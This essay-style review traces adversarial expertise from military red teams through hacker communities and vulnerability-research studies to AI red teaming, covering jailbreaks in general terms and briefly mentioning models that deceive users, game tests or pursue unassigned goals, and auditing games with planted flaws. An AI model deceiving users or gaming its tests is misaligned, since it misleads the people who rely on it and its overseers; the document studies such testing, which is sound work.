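# How adversarial expertise is built and passed on, and what AI red teaming inherits

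## What adversarial expertise is and how red teaming reached AI

Adversarial expertise is the skill of finding ways to make a system do what its makers did not intend. The largest organised field that uses it is offensive security, which tests computer systems by attacking them, usually with permission. Practitioners look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone can exploit to break a system's security. They practise in capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), where players exploit a planted flaw to obtain a hidden string, the flag, that proves they succeeded. Some earn money from bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report qualifying flaws. Many follow coordinated disclosure, which means they report a flaw privately and publish it after the maker has had time to fix it.

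AI companies hire from this trade and have adopted much of its vocabulary, above all the term red teaming, which means testing a plan, organisation or system by playing its opponent. AI red teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that its makers or the public learn how it fails. The term passed from military exercises to computer security and then to AI, gaining new meanings along the way.

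### From war games to computer security

The "red" in red teaming comes from wargaming, where the red team represented the enemy and the blue team the home side (StrategyPage, *Murphy's Law*, 2015). *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) dates the formal practice to the US government during the Cold War. The activity is older than the name, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, applies the term to games that the US Naval War College ran between 1923 and 1935 (*The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, 2003). Those games showed that aircraft carriers could act on their own, at a time when navies still planned around battleships.

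The Board defined red teams broadly, including devil's advocates and independent advisers as well as people who play the enemy, because all of them challenge an organisation at its own request. It thought the Pentagon's record with such teams was poor. Some of the causes were bureaucratic, such as teams losing their independence or sitting too far from decision-makers. Others had to do with skill. Teams playing an adversary tended to portray one much like themselves, and many very talented people were unsuited to the work by temperament or motivation. The Board singled out imagination as a quality to look for in members. It also noted that members often considered their time on a red team the best training they had ever had, an early hint that people learn this skill by doing it.

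One programme in the Defense Science Board's review deliberately left out experts. In the 1990s the US missile defence organisation began assigning small groups of young officers and civil servants, most of them recent engineering graduates, to defeat its own system. They had no classified information and worked with commercial electronics and standard machine tools. The programme's designers worried that specialists would overlook crude countermeasures, because expertise can narrow what a tester thinks to try. The groups completed more than a dozen missions, and some of the devices they built worked well enough to fly in tests. The Board could not tell whether any of this changed the missile defence programme, and it describes no expert team that tried the same problems for comparison.

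Computer security took up the practice in the 1960s, when time-sharing machines began to hold several users' programs in memory at once. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes how the US military came to worry about this. At a conference in 1967, Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told computer scientists to treat users' programs as hostile. By then the Rand Corporation, a research institute that worked for the government, had run penetration studies, experiments in bypassing the security controls of early time-sharing systems. In 1972 a panel under the consultant James P. Anderson told the Air Force that "tiger teams" had succeeded every time they attacked an existing system. The panel concluded that patching the holes was expensive and probably futile, and it asked for $8 million to research a different design, with the security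 functions in a small, separate core.

An unbroken run of break-ins is strong evidence that the systems were insecure but weak evidence that the attackers were skilled. Willis Ware of Rand later compared the operating systems of that decade to Swiss cheese, and almost any competent attacker could break into systems with that many holes. The attack success rate, the number AI testers quote most often, has the same problem. It is the share of attack attempts that a test counts as successful, and a high rate can come from a skilled attacker, a weak target or a lenient judge.

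The early testers did learn from the work, though. Edward Hunt, a researcher at William & Mary, used Defense Department technical studies from the 1970s onward to reconstruct how analysts who probed time-sharing systems became expert at penetrating them. American intelligence agencies later used that expertise in their own attacks. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* recounts a 1997 exercise in which an NSA red team penetrated the defence establishment's entire network in four days. The exercise also revealed foreign spies who were already inside.

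A second government team, at Sandia National Laboratories, described its method more fully in Sandia's *Keep telling yourself*. The team began by asking executives about their worst nightmares to work out what they most wanted to protect. Today this would be called building a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, how, and what needs protecting. The team then attacked using only publicly available techniques that it had announced beforehand, and still got in. If that account is right (it comes from the team's own employer), secret tools had little to do with the result. The skill lay in choosing and combining known methods, and in what one member, David Duggan, described as finding unintended uses for a system.

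### From computer security to AI

The proposal to do the same for AI came out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) urged developers to make extensive red teaming a priority, especially for critical systems. In an appendix that has held up better than this recommendation, they asked what skills a person needs to undermine an AI system, how many people have them, and how far they overlap with the skills needed to build one. They also asked whether red teams could find most of the serious vulnerabilities, or whether there was too much to attack.

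Two years later, many of the same people returned to the subject in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). They defined a red team exercise as a structured effort to find flaws in a plan, organisation or technical system. They observed that few AI developers knew much about threat modelling or about adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models that learn from data. They proposed a community of AI red teaming professionals who would work across companies, publish good practice and study cases together. In a footnote, they warned that if everyone in such a community came to use the same approach, this could create a false sense of security wherever that approach fell short. Both papers give the considered opinion of a large group and contain no experiments. They are useful here as a record of the gaps in knowledge that people in the field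 had already recognised.

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, according to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues that draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. Three other developers took different approaches in 2022. Google DeepMind had one language model write test cases to expose bad behaviour. This was an early case of automated red teaming, in which software, often another AI model, generates and judges attacks. OpenAI brought in experts to probe its image generator DALL·E 2. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack its models and let them decide what counted as harmful. President Biden defined AI red teaming in an executive order in October 2023, and the definition covered discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour and misuse. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

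So the phrase now covers at least three activities, and a person may be good at one and poor at the others.

The oldest form of AI red teaming is attacking the software around a model: the servers that run it, the data it draws on, and the tools and accounts it can reach. This is ordinary offensive security applied to a system that includes a model. Success is fairly easy to recognise because the owner usually has a policy on who may do what, and can check whether the attacker broke it.

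Most people now use the term to mean eliciting harmful output from a model. The tester types requests, watches how the model responds, and adapts. An input that gets a model to produce output its developer trained or configured it to refuse is called a jailbreak. Someone has to judge whether the output is harmful, and people disagree. Security professionals have objected that this is not red teaming because, as Singh and colleagues explain, a traditional red team examines the whole organisation, including its people and procedures, whereas a penetration test looks for exploitable weaknesses in a defined target. One security practitioner they interviewed described the job as telling a company that it needed a risk assessment, not as attacking models. Another interviewee said, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." A tester who acts as a malicious user may never find the harm that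 a model does to someone who asks it an innocent question.

The third activity is looking for unwanted aims or behaviour in the model itself, even when no outsider is attacking. The model might deceive its users, game its tests or pursue a goal that nobody gave it. The tester has no attacker to imitate and usually can't check the answer, because nobody knows in advance what the model has learned. To make answers checkable, researchers run auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden flaw in a model and others try to find it. The design resembles a CTF and shares the limitation that players know there is something to find.

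### Know-how, company and habit of mind

Good hackers often can't explain how they found a flaw, except to say that they looked at a page and it seemed off. They are drawing on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people can use but cannot fully put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that we know more than we can tell. His standard example was a face, which we recognise among thousands without being able to say how.

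The sociologist Harry Collins divided the idea up. In the 1970s he had studied physicists who were trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that none of them managed it from written accounts alone. They needed contact with someone who had already built one. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he separated three kinds of know-how that such contact can pass on:

- Relational tacit knowledge could go into words, but for social reasons it doesn't. People keep it secret, or fail to notice that the listener lacks it. A hacker's published write-up may leave out the two days of dead ends and the reason for trying that feature first. The lawyer who defended the 1997 exercise had to promise officials that it would not give away any penetration techniques.
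- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body and brain, as riding a bicycle does. The nearest thing in hacking is probably the analyst who scrolls through pages of machine code and stops at the odd part before knowing what is odd about it.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person picks it up only by spending time there. Hackers have a shared sense of which flaws are serious and which are trivial, and it shifts from year to year.

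These differences matter for codification, which means turning know-how into procedures, taxonomies, courses or checklists that others can follow. Relational knowledge should be possible to codify if the people who hold it are candid enough. Somatic knowledge may be hard to describe, but Collins saw no reason in principle why a machine could not do the same task by other means. He thought collective knowledge was the real barrier, because nobody knew how to build a machine that takes part in social life. He was writing before developers trained language models on enormous amounts of text that people in social groups write to one another, so his claim now needs testing.

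In *Situated Learning* (1991), Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger argued that people learn a craft by taking a growing part in a community of practice, a group that shares the work and its standards. Apprentice tailors in Liberia, one of their cases, began by sewing buttons and hems on garments that others had cut, and did the cutting only later. The newcomers did real work, but their mistakes did little harm. On a CTF team, the equivalent would be a first-year student who solves the easy problems and keeps notes while a veteran struggles with the hard one. If Lave and Wenger are right, a course that teaches the same facts outside such a group should produce weaker testers.

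Security people themselves more often talk about a mindset. In the classic statement of this idea, *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008) recalled opening a toy ant farm that contained no ants, only a card to send in with an address. A friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He argued that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people cannot help thinking about how to make them fail. He suspected that this habit is much harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking.

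Schneier was nonetheless hopeful about a course at the University of Washington in which Tadayoshi Kohno had students write security reviews of everyday things. One student had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and she considered how a thief could exploit that. This doesn't show whether the course taught her to think that way, since she may already have had the habit, and Schneier doesn't compare students before and after the course.

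Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a reply on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, added that people with the mindset are bothered even by failures that do no damage. Companies used to send automatic emails from a made-up address at donotreply.com, on the assumption that any replies would vanish. Then someone registered the domain and began to receive them, bank statements included. Several readers of the post were unconvinced that any of this was special to security. One wrote that a careful engineer already models accidental failures as if they were deliberate attacks. If that reader is right, part of what looks like a hacker's gift is ordinary engineering care, and ordinary teaching might supply it. (Whether AI alignment research needs the same mindset is a separate dispute.)

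### Four questions and the evidence for them

Four questions remain that evidence could at least partly answer. How does a person develop the skill? Can anyone write it down well enough for a stranger to use? Can software take it over? What does it lead people to pay attention to, and what do they neglect as a result?

Histories and ethnographies (studies by researchers who spend long periods among a group) can trace the skill over years and show what a community rewarded, but they cannot easily separate what the community taught from what its members brought with them. Interviews record what testers believe they do. If Polanyi was right, those accounts must be incomplete, so it helps to watch testers work as well. Scores from classrooms and contests can show improvement, but only on problems that somebody has already solved. Bug bounty records cover flaws in real systems that a company agreed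 to pay for, and leave out whatever it had put out of scope.

Controlled experiments, which give people or software the same task under different conditions, are the best guide to cause and effect, but they tend to last hours or days, while the skill takes years to develop. For the question about attention, the most direct evidence is the case report, an account of what a particular test caught and missed. Even a large number of case reports can't establish a failure rate, because a miss is recorded only after someone else finds the flaw.

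## Histories and ethnographies of hacker communities

Hackers in the 1980s had hardly any courses and few legal targets to practise on. They learned from one another, and most of what researchers know about that learning comes from asking them afterwards. The fullest history is *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), by Matt Goerzen, a researcher at the Data & Society institute, and Gabriella Coleman, an anthropologist. It draws on dozens of interviews and archival records to explain how an underground scene became a respectable workforce. It focuses more on how hackers won trust than on how they became skilled, so most of its evidence about learning is incidental.

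### Bulletin boards and closed crews

Hackers of that decade met on bulletin board systems, computers that people could dial into over a phone line to leave messages and files. Goerzen and Coleman's essay *Hacking Security* describes how hackers used these boards to swap tips on getting into the machines then joining the early internet. System administrators often lurked on the same boards and used the tips to learn how to defend their users.

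The better material circulated in private. *Anti-security*, a short piece by Coleman and Goerzen, describes exclusive crews that doubled as secret intellectual societies. Members competed to find vulnerabilities and write exploits (programs that take advantage of them), and traded their secrets for other people's discoveries. Most of this was illegal, though typically not malicious. It gave them an expert understanding of how systems fail, which many later used for defence.

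A beginner with no finds to barter probably had little way into the crews, which would have favoured people who had already taught themselves a good deal. That makes it hard to treat the crews as schools, because a group that admits only talented people will turn out experts whether or not it teaches them anything.

Tim Jordan and Paul Taylor put more weight on teaching in *A Sociology of Hackers* (1998). They argued that hackers belonged to a community that provided training and support, with its own journals and conferences, and were not the disturbed loners that commentators often described. The community was anonymous and overwhelmingly male, and its members came and went. Keeping a break-in secret made a hacker safer from the police, but it brought no credit and no help with the next one.

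### Zines and mailing lists

In the mid-1990s, after a wave of well-publicised arrests, some hackers began to publish what they had kept to themselves. They used zines (homemade magazines, by then often electronic) such as *Phrack*, and email lists, the most important of which was Bugtraq. Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq in November 1993 and opened it to anyone who wanted to share a vulnerability and discuss how to fix it.

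CERT, the computer emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University, was already issuing official advisories when the Bugtraq mailing list began, but it processed each report first and might leave out the details. Bugtraq at first had no moderator. Goerzen and Coleman recount in *From subversives to CEOs*, an abridgement of their report, that the list's first archived post took its subject line from a recent CERT advisory. A mathematician at the University of Florida replied with thanks for getting the information "without a bunch of legal noise".

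The practice of publishing flaws in detail instead of keeping them secret became known as full disclosure. Its supporters argued that the underground already knew many of the attacks, so publication let administrators check their own systems and pushed software companies to make repairs. Opponents replied that it armed attackers, and that forcing companies to act in this way was close to extortion. The security columnists behind the manual *Hacking Exposed* defended full disclosure in *Anti-hacking method of full disclosure under attack*. They recommended securing a site by breaking into it, an approach they credited to Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema. Marcus Ranum (2000), a security engineer, thought the field had been far too indulgent towards hackers. He complained that people had dismissed break-ins as high-spirited curiosity in the first phase of internet security. He expected hackers to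 respond by flooding his email and tampering with his phone bill.

Much of this dispute depends on how many attackers already knew about a given flaw when someone published it, which nobody could observe. If most of them did, publication mainly helped defenders catch up. If the flaw was new to everyone, publication gave attackers a way into systems whose administrators were slow to install repairs. Goerzen and Coleman show how full disclosure changed the standing of hackers, but they don't have the data to show whether it reduced break-ins.

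The lists mattered for learning because people could read them without belonging to a crew. Posts from NASA and the research organisation MITRE appeared alongside posts from hackers with addresses at crimelab.com and dis.org. Goerzen and Coleman call Bugtraq a trading zone, where academics, administrators, company staff and hackers could use each other's knowledge. *Phrack* carried longer lessons, including a 1996 tutorial on exploiting a common class of memory error by Elias Levy, who then ran Bugtraq. A generation of security people learned from it, so strangers can learn at least some adversarial expertise from text. However, the tutorial assumed that readers already knew low-level programming, and nobody counted how many people tried it and failed.

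Bugtraq readers also learned that a finding should be specific, technical and open to checking by others. Some posters began to use their real names. One of Goerzen and Coleman's interviewees had wanted a career in the industry from early on, and so wanted credit for past work under a real name as well as a handle. The list's openness also let in noise, so Chasin introduced moderation in June 1995. Moderators later used it to keep out stolen credit card numbers and exploit code that contained hidden attacks on whoever ran it.

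### Conferences and the campaign against Microsoft

Newcomers learned more from conferences than from reading a list about which finds other hackers admired and whom they trusted. Fred Turner, a historian of computing culture, examined a 1984 hackers' conference and argued that changing the meaning of "hacker" took face-to-face ideological work. By the late 1990s the security scene had DEF CON, a large, informal gathering in Las Vegas, and Black Hat, its more businesslike sister event. According to Black Hat, Jeff Moss founded it in 1997 so that security professionals could hear candid talk about threats without sales pitches.

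Software companies had been telling hackers that the flaws they reported were only "theoretical". The L0pht, a Boston group, took this as a challenge and adopted the slogan "make the theoretical practical". The group's first home was a workshop where the wives of two founders made and sold hats, according to Decipher's oral history *We Got to Be Cool About This*.

Microsoft became the main target. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that let anyone with administrator access extract scrambled passwords from Windows NT, which Microsoft was marketing as the secure choice. Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw and said it only highlighted the need to protect administrator accounts. Microsoft and its critics disagreed about the threat model, since Microsoft assumed that an administrator was trustworthy, while its critics were thinking about what an intruder could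 do after becoming one. The L0pht released its own password tool, which it said was meant to help administrators recover lost passwords.

That summer a hacker known as Hobbit listed Microsoft's failings in a talk at Black Hat. Paul Leach, the company's director of NT architecture, interrupted from the audience to say that Hobbit had one mechanism wrong. Microsoft staff then met Hobbit and two other critics for dinner in Las Vegas. One of the critics, Yobie Benjamin, called the dinner a good first effort. The other, Peiter Zatko of the L0pht, known as Mudge, left certain that the Microsoft people had been made to attend, and said he had nearly walked out after seven minutes.

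The most famous demonstration came in 1998 from another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow. Its tool, Back Orifice, let people with little technical knowledge control a Windows machine remotely, with or without the user's consent. The group's motto was "Global domination through media saturation", and it aimed the release at journalists as much as at engineers. When Microsoft condemned the tool, a member calling himself Deth Veggie issued a "morality alert" that invited the public to judge which side looked worse. Like full disclosure, releasing the tool created a risk that the group could not control, since anyone could download it and use it on a stranger.

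By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security Microsoft's highest priority. Goerzen and Coleman give the hackers much of the credit, and their interviews support the idea that years of public embarrassment made the company listen. But a history of one company can't separate the hackers' influence from other pressures that arrived at about the same time. Two self-spreading programs, Code Red and Nimda, had hit Microsoft software badly in 2001, and the attacks of September 11 had made security a national preoccupation.

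### Hats and jobs

Hackers who wanted work had to convince employers that they were safe to hire, and they did so partly with a vocabulary borrowed from westerns. A black hat breaks into systems illegally or for malicious ends, a white hat works with permission or in cooperation with the systems' makers, and a grey hat falls somewhere between. Goerzen and Coleman explain that a hat described how willing someone was to work inside or outside the law. It didn't indicate skill, and white hats and black hats often had the same training.

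The labels helped companies think about an unfamiliar risk. *How to Hire a Hacker*, a paper for the Business History Conference, traces how executives and journalists debated through the 1990s whether hackers could reform and guard the networks they used to attack. "Ethical hacking" came out of that debate, though employers never fully settled the status of hackers.

In 2000 the L0pht merged with @stake, a new security firm that advertised the hackers on its payroll. Microsoft hired Window Snyder, a member of the Boston scene who had worked at @stake. She started BlueHat, a conference that brought hackers to the company. A L0pht member described the policy to Goerzen and Coleman as "If you can't beat them, hire them". Zatko moved into government work and eventually ran cybersecurity research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

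Firms gave hackers legal permission to attack systems, clients who wanted reports, and colleagues to learn from. A young employee could get supervised practice on real systems without fear of prison. @stake trained a new generation this way, including Alex Stamos, later Facebook's security chief, who has argued that the profession neglects the harm people do by using products exactly as designed. Hackers also worked out coordinated disclosure with software makers, and some helped set up the first bug bounties. The new jobs also suited people who had never felt quite at home in the underground. Goerzen and Coleman give the examples of Snyder and Katie Moussouris, who both took prominent roles in bringing hacker methods into companies and government.

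Not every employer thought the underground produced good testers. In an interview in VNU Net's *Hacking the hackers*, the head of X-Force, a commercial security research team, said he had interviewed black hats who wanted to change sides and had hired none of them. He found most hackers lazy, and preferred to hire mathematics or computer science graduates from good universities and teach them security. His view challenges the idea that the craft needs a hacker's upbringing. But neither he nor the firms that boasted of their hackers offered a comparison of the two kinds of recruit, and both had a commercial reputation to promote.

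### The hackers who wanted secrecy back

Others in the underground regarded all this as a sell-out. In the early 2000s they joined a loose and often contradictory movement called anti-security, whose members doubted that it was good for vulnerabilities to be publicly known. Many thought only underground hackers should know about them. Goerzen and Coleman call this outlook aristocratic, and it would have returned the craft to the closed crews. When the security business kept growing anyway, some members urged their peers to break into white hats' systems, in a campaign named after Project Mayhem in the film *Fight Club*. They succeeded so often that security professionals came to regard being hacked as a rite of passage.

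Part of the anti-security argument has lasted. Publishing a flaw helps whoever is best placed to use it, and that may be a government. Around 2010 an offshoot of the activist network Anonymous took the name AntiSec and broke into organisations to leak documents. Its members objected to what companies and states did with security technology, above all surveillance, and no longer shamed them for weak security. A hacker known as Phineas Fisher later leaked files from firms that sold hacking tools to governments. Citizen Lab, a research group founded at the University of Toronto in 2001 and partly inspired by the Cult of the Dead Cow, used auditing and threat modelling to help civil society.

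Hackers with similar skills disagreed about whom those skills should serve. In *Hacker Practice*, Coleman and Alex Golub argue that no single hacker ethic exists and that hackers draw on several moral traditions at once. A company that recruits from "the hacker community" therefore recruits from one part of it.

### Hacking as a craft

Ethnographers have studied what hackers do day to day, which is more relevant to skill than what they believe. In *Craft(y)ness* (2015), the criminologist Kevin Steinmetz combined fieldwork with an analysis of texts and concluded that hacking closely resembles craftwork. He listed eight shared features. Three concern attitude: deep commitment, a distinctive mentality and a leaning towards transgression. Four concern the work: an emphasis on skill, a sense of owning one's tools, a common experience of being absorbed in a task, and more interest in the process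 than in the result. The eighth is "guild-like social and learning structures", which fits Lave and Wenger's account of apprenticeship.

This argument is circular, though. Steinmetz told his university, K-State, that people who break into systems only for the outcome may not count as hackers in the full sense, because they lack a craftsman's dedication. If dedication is part of the definition, it is unsurprising to find that hackers are dedicated. A bored criminal who breaks into systems efficiently for money also has adversarial expertise, but this approach excludes that person. *Craft(y)ness* is good evidence about a culture that values skill, but it doesn't show whether a person needs the culture to acquire the skill.

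For his doctoral research, Thomas Holt (2005) studied hacker forums, interviewed hackers and observed DEF CON. He also found that hackers ranked one another by technical knowledge and by commitment to learning more. Because two researchers with different material agree on this, it is fairly safe to say that the communities rewarded skill, whatever they did to produce it.

Coleman's *Coding Freedom* (2012) is the best-known ethnography of hackers, but its subjects mostly write free software, which anyone may inspect and change, and do not break into things. According to her CV (2026), she did the research in San Francisco and the Netherlands, with funding from 2001 to 2003. She paid close attention to cleverness and humour. A joke hidden in a program or an unexpectedly elegant trick shows other hackers how good its maker is, and newcomers learn what the group admires by getting the joke. She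 also described how Debian, a volunteer project that produces an operating system, admits new developers. Applicants have to prove their identity, discuss the project's principles and demonstrate technical ability. Debian had written these requirements down, but it still relied on existing members to judge whether applicants met them.

Hackers today keep much of this self-image. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, surveyed hackers for *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026), and 95% of respondents called hacking an art form. People who answer a bounty company's survey are a particular group, so the figure is weak evidence about hackers elsewhere.

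### Habits the history left

In the 1990s, after years of hearing that flaws were theoretical, security people learned to settle arguments by demonstrating a working attack. The habit has served them well because a working attack is hard to deny. It works less well for problems that no single demonstration can capture. Showing that a system treats one group of users slightly worse than another, for example, requires comparing many ordinary cases.

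Hackers also came to build their reputations on striking finds. A new discovery won attention on Bugtraq or at a conference, while someone who spent a month confirming that a system was sound had nothing to present. This incentive probably led to deep knowledge of surprising failures and patchy knowledge of everything else, but that is a guess because the histories don't measure coverage. People who share jailbreaks in online communities now compete for attention in much the same way.

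Microsoft's denials gave hackers good reason to distrust vendors, and hackers also believed that companies fix what embarrasses them. Goerzen and Coleman acknowledge that these hackers won by picking fights as well as by technical ability, and think they lost that edge once they took jobs in the industry. Staff testers can see more of a system than any outsider, but employers do not usually pay them to question the business model. Publicity also favours flaws that make a good story. In its announcement of Coleman and Goerzen's 2021 talk on their work, *Security by Spectacle*, the Berkman Klein Center asked how spectacle functions in security problems raised by AI. The history suggests that spectacle will draw attention to dramatic failures first.

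### Whose history this is

Nearly all of this rests on the memories of people who became respected professionals, describing their youth decades later to researchers who wanted to know how they became respected. Archived posts help because they show what someone wrote in 1995, regardless of what that person remembers now. But they don't cover the private crews, where much of the teaching presumably happened.

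One participant who was present for much of the period wrote on the Shostack + Friends Blog that Goerzen and Coleman had captured it well. He objected only that they had credited later groups with taking up the issues of surveillance and the targeting of activists. The cypherpunks, who promoted encryption as a defence against government monitoring, had worked on both in the mid-1990s, and many of them were also hackers. His correction is useful, but he belongs to the same circle, and the hackers who went to prison, gave up or stayed underground had less opportunity to comment.

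Survivorship bias, the tendency to study only those who succeeded, affects conclusions about how hackers become skilled. Suppose a thousand teenagers read the same bulletin boards in 1988 and thirty became famous. Interviews with those thirty would suggest that bulletin boards make experts. Learning how often the boards failed would require finding the other 970, which nobody has done. *Repurposing the hacker*, an essay on how industry absorbs hacking, makes a related complaint about research that examines one hacker project after another. Each case study describes another resourceful outsider, while companies put the outsiders' inventions to their own use.

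The people in these studies are also alike. Steinmetz's *Hacked* concludes that most hackers come from the middle class and discusses racial and gender disparities in the group he studied. Coleman's *From Internet Farming to Weapons of the Geek* (2017) calls hackers a socially and economically privileged group. A teenager in the 1980s needed a computer, a phone line and a lot of free time, and those who lacked them never got far enough for a crew to consider them. Conferences added another barrier. A regular speaker at security events, writing for CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, described rooms with thirty men and one woman or none, and noted reports of women being groped and harassed at professional meetings.

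Most of the famous groups, and the companies they embarrassed, were American. A hacker who learned in São Paulo or Moscow in the same years may have had quite different teachers, and perhaps no security industry to join afterward. Since August 2024 Coleman has advised *Where Warlocks Stay Up Late*, an oral history project on cybersecurity, and in January 2025 she held a workshop at Harvard on archiving hackers. The oral history concentrates on pioneering figures, so it will preserve more detail about the people who succeeded.

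## Interviews with and observation of vulnerability finders at work

Hackers who look back on the bulletin boards rarely describe, step by step, how they examined an unfamiliar program. Researchers have since interviewed people who find vulnerabilities for a living about how they work, and in a few cases have watched them do it.

The best-known interview study is *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), by Daniel Votipka of the University of Maryland and colleagues. They interviewed 10 software testers, who check a company's products before release, and 15 white-hat hackers, who mostly search products already in use. Votipka explained the practical motive in his dissertation, *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* (2020). Companies relied on security experts to go through their code by hand, and there were too few experts.

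### Six steps from first look to report

The interviewers used hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a job into a goal, the steps toward it and the smaller actions within each step. Participants listed what they did when looking for vulnerabilities, then talked through each item. Votipka and his colleagues combined the answers into six steps. To see how the steps fit together, suppose a tester is examining a public library's app that lets each member book study rooms for up to two hours a day.

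She starts with information gathering, finding out who built the app, what flaws people have reported in it and what has changed recently. The release notes mention a new button for extending a booking. In the next step, program understanding, she books a room, cancels it, and works out that the app checks the two-hour limit whenever a member makes a booking.

Then she maps the attack surface, all the places where an outsider can give the program input. In this app, they include the booking form, the waiting list and the new extension button. During exploration, she tries each one in ways the designers may not have expected and discovers that she can keep extending one booking until she has the room all day.

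Now she has to decide whether this is a vulnerability, a step Votipka and his colleagues call vulnerability recognition. The librarians might want long bookings in exam week, in which case the app is working as intended. She concludes that it is a flaw, because one member could book every room and shut everyone else out. In the last step, reporting, she writes down how to reproduce the problem and whom it would harm, since a developer who doesn't see the harm may not fix it.

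People rarely go through these steps in order. The middle four form a loop. For example, what the tester learns from the extension button might send her back to find out how the waiting list works. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, which reports a military experiment, later added a step for deliberately choosing which software to examine.

A beginner could follow all six steps and find nothing. In the library example, most of the skill lies in suspecting the extension button, and the steps don't help with that.

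### Why hackers and testers get different results

Hackers and testers described much the same process. Votipka and his colleagues attributed the differences in what they found to four factors:

- experience of finding vulnerabilities
- knowledge of the underlying system, such as the programming language or operating system
- access to the development process
- motivation

Testers had better access, because they could read internal documents and ask a developer what a feature was for. Hackers often had to guess, and had more trouble convincing developers that a flaw was serious. The two groups also had different motivations, partly because bug bounties paid hackers for particular kinds of findings.

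Testers and hackers differed most in experience. A tester might spend years on one company's product and learn the few kinds of flaw it tends to have. Hackers moved between programs, read other people's bug reports, talked to other hackers and practised on hacking exercises, so they had seen more kinds of vulnerability and could recognise more of them. If that is right, a better procedure won't help testers much, because they already follow roughly the one hackers use. The researchers recommended exposing testers to more kinds of flaw.

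The explanation is plausible, but the interviews can't establish it. The researchers did not give both groups the same program and count what each found. People with a talent for the work may also seek out more varied targets, so skill could account for some of the variety. The comparison was also between two occupations, testers and hackers, and a tester with twenty years in the job is not a novice, even if a hacker with five has seen more kinds of vulnerability.

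### Watching reverse engineers

Experts do many things automatically and leave them out when they describe their work. So for their next study, *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2020) asked reverse engineers to show what they did. Reverse engineers work out what a program does without its source code, the readable text that its programmers wrote. Some do this to find vulnerabilities and others to understand malicious software.

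Each of the 16 participants picked a program they had recently analysed and repeated the analysis with the same tools, nearly always on a shared screen. The sessions lasted 70 minutes on average. The interviewer had six years of professional experience in reverse engineering, so he could follow the work and ask why a participant had stopped at one line and passed over another. He used a version of the Critical Decision Method, an interview technique in which experts go back through one real case and answer questions about each decision.

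Votipka and colleagues saw three phases in participants' work. In the overview phase, participants tried to get a rough idea of the whole program, and 15 of the 16 listed the pieces of text it contained and the system functions it used. They then scanned the parts that looked promising. When they had a specific question, they turned to focused experimentation, usually by running the program under controlled conditions to test a guess. Once they had an answer, they went back to scanning.

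The vulnerability finders read very little of the code in full, and none read more than 50 lines closely during a session. They looked for what researchers call beacons, familiar patterns that suggest what a piece of code is for. One man was reading a short function line by line when he noticed that it counted from 0 to 51. That suggested a deck of cards, and a variable named "hold" suggested poker, so he decided he knew enough and moved on.

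This behaviour fits recognition-primed decision-making, a theory that the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed from studies of firefighters and military officers. According to the theory, an expert sees that a situation resembles an earlier one and acts on the resemblance without comparing options. Fourteen of the 16 reverse engineers relied first on experience when deciding where to look. When experience didn't help, they used simple rules, such as starting with the largest function.

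Everyone in that study had at least three years' experience, so the researchers could not compare them with beginners. Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *RE-Mind*. They built a website that looked like a standard reverse engineering tool and recorded 72 people solving two small puzzles, for a total of 272 hours. The site blurred everything except the block of code (a short run of instructions) under the participant's mouse pointer, so the researchers could measure how long each participant looked at each block.

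The two puzzles contained 155 blocks, 94 of which mattered to the solution. The median expert never looked at 24 of the blocks, compared with 6 for the median novice. Experts also dismissed about 22% of blocks after a single glance of under two seconds, compared with 7% for novices. Both groups spent about a second and a half on a block when they first saw it, but novices returned to blocks more often, making 4,326 visits on average compared with 1,368 for experts.

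The finding that experts were faster is partly circular, because Mantovani and colleagues sorted people into experts and novices partly by how long they took. Anyone who took longer than 172 minutes, the slowest time among participants who said they did this work often, counted as a novice. It is still informative that the experts saved time by reading less of the program, since they could instead have read every block faster. Unexpectedly, novices and experts both spent about 8% of their time in the second puzzle on functions that had nothing to do with the answer. The researchers suspected that novices were so slow on the difficult parts that the time they wasted elsewhere looked small as a proportion.

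The two studies' findings differ on whether experts start with an overview of the code. All 16 of Votipka's participants wanted a broad picture first, although five said they sometimes skipped it when the starting point was obvious. Mantovani and colleagues checked for a pattern found in research on ordinary programmers, who tend to go through 70% of the code in the first 30% of their time. Among the experts, 36% did this, compared with 69% of the novices, and the five fastest experts made no initial survey.

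The size of the programs probably explains much of this. The puzzles had 146 and 207 lines of source code, whereas Votipka's participants had spent several hours to weeks on the programs they showed. The blurring also made skimming tedious. And the researchers measured different things, since someone who reads a list of the text in a program gets an overview without visiting many blocks. So the puzzle results give little reason to tell a tester facing a large, unfamiliar system to skip the survey.

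Fourteen of Votipka's 16 participants took notes, and 14 renamed variables to make the code easier to follow. In the puzzle study, neither habit had a statistically significant link with performance. Program size may again explain the difference, since a person can probably keep a 200-line program in mind but not a large one.

### Intuition and checklists

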